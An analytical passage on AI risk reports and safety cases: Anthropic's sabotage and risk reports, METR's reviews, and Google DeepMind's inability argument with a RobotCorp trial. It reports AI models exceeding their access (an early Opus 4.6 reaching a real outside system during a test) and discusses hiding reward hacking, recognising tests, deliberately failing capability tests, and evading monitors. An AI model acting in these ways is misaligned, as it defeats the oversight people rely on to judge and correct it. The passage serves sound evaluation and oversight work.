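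Both sides could be right about different companies. A safety case probably improves a team's thinking if the team will change its plans when the argument fails, and probably harms it otherwise. Greenblatt's prediction is about whole companies deciding whether to keep building powerful AI, where stopping would be extremely expensive. The committee deciding about the monitor has an easier choice, because if the case fails, the agents keep working and a person still approves their edits. The committee can write down that rule before anyone starts on the case.

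## How AI risk reports use clean records and what reviewers replied

Anthropic has published a series of reports on how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. It concluded each time that the risk was low or very low, partly because nobody had seen the models do anything dangerous enough to suggest a higher risk. Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with the conclusions but have increasingly doubted the reasons given for them.

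### The pilot report of October 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed Claude Opus 4 as practice for a report that Anthropic's policy would require for more capable models. They concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not completely negligible. Sabotage here means the model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as secretly holding back on safety research or tampering with its successor's training data.

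METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the outside review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR lists three general claims behind Anthropic's conclusion.

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of work without a person.
2. On complex tasks it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
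3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Observed failures support the first claim, because Opus 4 often made clear errors on long tasks. The third claim depends much more on what nobody had observed in audits or after the model's release. Bowman and colleagues were only moderately confident that Opus 4 lacked dangerous goals and the ability to carry out complex sabotage undetected. They didn't think these general points were enough, so they also examined nine specific routes to sabotage.

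METR agreed with the conclusion and the first claim, and "mostly" agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that a model could learn to act on a bad goal without ever writing about it, much as a person can have a habit without thinking about it. Reading the model's written reasoning would then not reveal the goal. The model might also recognise tests without writing about them, which would weaken the clean results from Anthropic's audits. METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

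Anthropic tried to show that its audits would catch a misaligned model. Its researchers trained a model with a hidden fault and asked auditors to find it, which is a version of planting violations to test a monitor. The auditors succeeded, but METR pointed out that the fault was broad, common and easy to trigger. Finding it showed little about whether they would notice a rare or subtle one.

Anthropic also argued that Opus 4 had not learned to hide reward hacking. During training, mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning declined at about the same rate as the hacks Anthropic caught in its code. Anthropic expected the mentions to decline faster if the model was learning to hide its hacking. METR replied that nobody knows what rates to expect from a model that is learning to do this, so it is unclear how strongly the observation counts against hiding.

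METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, and to share them with reviewers, if it wanted arguments from "not finding any concerning incidents" to be more convincing. It also suggested testing the monitors on incidents that people had found by other means, as the invented developer did with its forty violations.

The review also changed some of the evidence. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because such pressure can teach a model to hide bad reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outsider who could read only the published version would have had no reason to ask.

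### Weeks of public use without an incident

In February 2026, Anthropic also concluded that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version of 11 February, and METR also reviewed a revision it received on 3 March. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought that several subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

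METR's main doubt was whether the alignment assessment, Anthropic's search for misaligned behaviour in a model, was sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of the tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

METR then relied on a clean record itself, writing that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". The lack of demonstrations is much stronger evidence than the lack of incidents. People who discover that a new model can do something remarkable usually tell everyone. If the model had been far more capable than Anthropic's tests showed, there might have been a 90% chance of somebody noticing within weeks, which would make the lack of demonstrations ten times as likely with a model without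 such abilities. But a model waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave would probably cause no incident in its first few weeks. If the chance of one was 5%, the lack of incidents would be only 1.05 times as likely with a model that wasn't waiting.

An early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real computer system in January 2026, during a cybersecurity test rather than in public use. The model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found this case only in August. METR's statement about public deployment was still accurate, but the failure had gone unrecognised for about seven months.

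Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three similar incidents. While preparing material to share with METR, it noticed that this search had missed a set of transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

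The sample size for judging the wider search is four, not 481 million, because only four incidents are known to have given it a chance to miss something. By the zero-failure formula, finding all four is consistent with missing up to 53% of such incidents. This may be too pessimistic, since contact with a real outside system tends to leave recognisable traces. But all four incidents came from tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew about them before it started the wider search.

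### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models the company had in mid-July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

The argument now had eight main claims and no longer assumed a clean record. Anthropic claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. A separate claim covers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic also argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if its other claims are wrong. For general misalignment that nobody has discovered,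 it calls prevention only "somewhat likely".

The claim about unknown general misalignment relies most heavily on the absence of observed misalignment. Anthropic bases it on experience with its earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an examination of how it trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. Individually, two of these support only the conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", and the other two support at most "unlikely", but Anthropic argues that together they make it "very unlikely".

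That step is reasonable if the supports are independent. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 50% and each support divides the odds by three. Four independent supports would bring the chance down to about 1.2%. But at least two of them depend on Anthropic's ability to recognise severe misalignment. If all four depended on it completely, they would count as one, and the chance would still be 25%. The actual figure is presumably between 1.2% and 25%.

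Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. The models might have more covert ability than it believes or recognise tests more often, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. The company had also learned that some of its safeguards were weaker than it had thought. According to rud.is, it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier connected with chemical and biological weapons, and raised its past risk rating for that category. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the company also disclosed an instance of unrestricted agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

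In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

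| Report | Anthropic's conclusion | METR on the conclusion | METR on the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on Claude Opus 4 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed | Mostly agreed, but bad goals might leave no trace in written reasoning |
| February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, partly because weeks of public use had been uneventful | Several subclaims weak, and the tests perhaps not sensitive enough |
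| August 2026, mainly on Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low | Agreed as a best guess | Limited capabilities were the main reason, and the evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment |

### Right about the risk, short of the proof

A reviewer can agree with a report's conclusion and still find the case for it inadequate, because judging that a risk is probably low requires less proof than confidently ruling out a high one. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that the risk is low before opening the report, simply because the models aren't capable enough to do much harm. Suppose the evidence in the report is twice as likely if the risk is low as if it is high. The reviewer ends up 97.4% sure and agrees with the conclusion. If the decision requires 99.9%, the developer still hasn't met its burden of proof, and most of the reviewer's confidence came from their earlier view of the models' capabilities,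 not from the report.

The reason for a low risk also determines how long it stays low. Roughly,

chance of catastrophe = chance that the model is dangerously misaligned × chance that such a model would succeed

If a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model would have a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the overall risk is 0.02%. A developer could correctly report that figure with almost no evidence that its model is aligned. If the next model is just as likely to be misaligned but would succeed 5% of the time, the risk rises fiftyfold to 1%, even though the audits haven't changed. Years of clean audits would be reassuring about the new model only if they could have found misalignment in the old one, and METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

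Bowman and colleagues called their pilot a risk report rather than a safety case because they weren't arguing that Anthropic had reached any particular level of safety. This was candid, but it left the pilot without a standard it could fail to meet. Anthropic's February 2026 policy, by contrast, calls for a "strong argument" that risks are under control. The August report probably meets that standard if "strong" means that a sceptical reviewer would accept its conclusion as a best guess, but METR clearly did not think the argument was strong enough to rule out misalignment.

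Reviewers have also judged conclusions separately from the arguments for them in other parts of these reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepted that this risk was low for the July models, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A warning threshold is meant to prompt preparation while the risk is still low, so being right about the present risk does little to make up for a late warning.

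### What outside readers can check

METR saw evidence in all of these reviews that the public did not. In 2025 little was withheld from the public. Anthropic removed some technical details from the pilot report and marked each redaction. METR compared both versions and judged the redactions reasonable, since the details could have helped competitors. Only two redactions affected METR's assessment: an estimate of how far Anthropic had scaled up the training of Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

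The gap between the public and internal versions of Anthropic's reports mattered more in October 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the August report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing. Examples left out of the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

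METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out in early November without most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic had removed it. The company said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of the August report said about this acceleration. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. One of its indicators implied 1.97. Both versions can be accurate, but only readers of the private one would know how close to two the company thought the figure was.

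For an outside reader, the main evidence is METR's verdict, which has some value. For example, if METR would endorse a low rating 90% of the time when the risk was low and 30% of the time when it wasn't, its endorsement would triple the odds that the risk was low. But outsiders have little basis for estimating those percentages, and they can't check the rating by examining the evidence themselves. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

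Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so the field's greatest need is to produce much more evidence. Publishing it would let other companies try the same safeguards and let scientists with no stake in faster progress reach their own conclusions. It would also let readers tell rigorous evaluators from lenient ones, which they can't do if both publish only a verdict. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. In legal terms, a company that gives evidence privately to a single reviewer meets its burden of production only towards that reviewer.

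### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

If the risk is low mainly because a model's capabilities are limited, a developer could argue from those limits directly. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind did so in a 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5, and a 2026 review led by Stephen Barrett examined their argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) summarises both the safety case and the review.

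Phuong and colleagues argued that a scheming model would need both stealth and situational awareness to do severe harm inside Google. Stealth meant getting around oversight as well as a highly skilled person could, and situational awareness meant having a basic understanding of what it is and how people are using and watching it. They tested the model for both abilities and concluded that it had neither, and so couldn't cause severe harm by scheming even if it tried.

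A test of ability provides a different kind of evidence from a clean record. A clean record shows that a model hasn't misbehaved, which could be because it has good goals or because it is waiting for a chance to misbehave. To test ability, researchers ask the model to do something difficult and see whether it fails. If it really can't do the task, its goals matter much less. In the formula above, good behaviour is evidence about the first factor and inability is evidence about the second.

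The argument works only if the model was trying to succeed at the tests. A scheming model might fail on purpose, and according to Barrett and colleagues, the tests of situational awareness included nothing to prevent this. Without such precautions, the claim that the model can't do something weakens to the claim that nobody has seen it do so, which is another clean record.

Barrett and colleagues raised several other defeaters. The stealth tests were deliberately less realistic than actual use, and the human scores used for comparison were noisy. A model with more tools or a longer memory might be stealthier than the one tested. An AI might also do harm without stealth, by acting faster than people can respond. They concluded that the tests gave only weak support to the claim that the model lacked these abilities in real deployment. They also think this was really an argument about control,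 meaning that the safeguards would contain the model, rather than purely an argument from inability, because it assumed that Google's own oversight was in place.

Even a sound argument from inability eventually stops applying, probably sooner than a clean record does. An old model's clean record may or may not apply to its replacement, but developers build new models to do things the old ones couldn't. In 2025 Anthropic could point to errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes, while METR was already recommending ways to establish an upper limit on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. By August 2026 Anthropic's first claim was only that its models were unlikely to have strong *covert* capabilities. rud.is reports that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests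 to show what they couldn't do.

Barrett and colleagues expect arguments from inability to stop working soon for the most capable models. They cite a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent showed stealth and situational awareness. A developer could instead argue that its model is aligned and so wouldn't cause harm in any setting, but Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case that shows this.

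### A robot maker tries to use its supplier's safety case

In the same paper, published in August 2026, Barrett and colleagues describe a trial with an invented company called RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. RobotCorp already has a safety case for code written by people, so the new one has to deal with what could go wrong when an AI writes the code, whether through the AI's mistakes or its scheming. For twelve weeks, four people from fields including safety engineering and philosophy played the company's experts and its decision-maker, with support from a team leader and the developer of the method.

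They started with Google DeepMind's safety case, as an engineer would start with the supplier's documentation for a part. It was of little use to them. Its main claim covered use inside Google, where Google's own staff and systems watch the agents, and a customer who buys the model doesn't get that monitoring. The case also didn't define "severe harm". Barrett's review had taken it to mean losses above $1 billion, but RobotCorp could accept no more than $10 million, so a $500 million failure would be consistent with the supplier's claim and fifty times the customer's limit. The case also had the unresolved defeaters from the review.

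RobotCorp couldn't fill these gaps itself, because it could test the agent on its own code but couldn't inspect how Google had trained the model. So the team stopped trying to show that the agent was harmless and planned their own controls. They would monitor the agent's code and change the robots to limit the damage if harmful code got through, but they had no evidence yet that these controls would work. Their draft aimed for a risk of 1 in 10,000, a figure they couldn't derive from anything. By the rule of three, supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. The team eventually changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in developing the controls and gathering evidence.

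Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply a component safety case with each model, as makers of safety-critical parts do in other industries. In it, the supplier would state the conditions under which its claims hold and what the customer must do to keep them true. The supplier would also describe the model's known failure modes, with enough information about their likelihood for the customer to judge whether its own controls are adequate, and include test results for a specific version of the model that show how capable an opponent those controls might face. In the trial, moving from Gemini 2.5 to a later version would have suspended the agent's right to add code until RobotCorp had checked the new version.

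The trial was a role-play with no real evidence, and Barrett led both it and the earlier review, so it isn't independent confirmation that the Google DeepMind case was weak. Phuong and colleagues also didn't write their case for customers, so it's hardly a fault that the case didn't suit them. But a real robot maker would face the same gap. The burden of proof passes to the buyer at each sale, while the model's supplier keeps most of the evidence about it. The robot maker has to satisfy its own customers and regulators that its robots are safe without most of that evidence. A factory that buys the robots knows even less, and the people who work beside them may not know that an AI wrote any of the code.

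Some of this is reasonable. RobotCorp knows how close its robots come to people and how quickly someone can stop them, so it should bear the burden of persuasion for its own product. The burden of production for facts about the model is better placed on the supplier, who can get them most easily. Otherwise thousands of customers would each have to investigate the same model, with less access than METR has had.

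A component safety case could still leave customers with most of the work. A supplier that wanted to avoid blame could attach conditions that few customers can meet, such as requiring an experienced engineer to read every line the agent writes. Google could probably afford that, but for RobotCorp it might cancel out the savings that made the agent attractive. The supplier could also withhold details of failures for the same commercial reasons that Anthropic gave METR.
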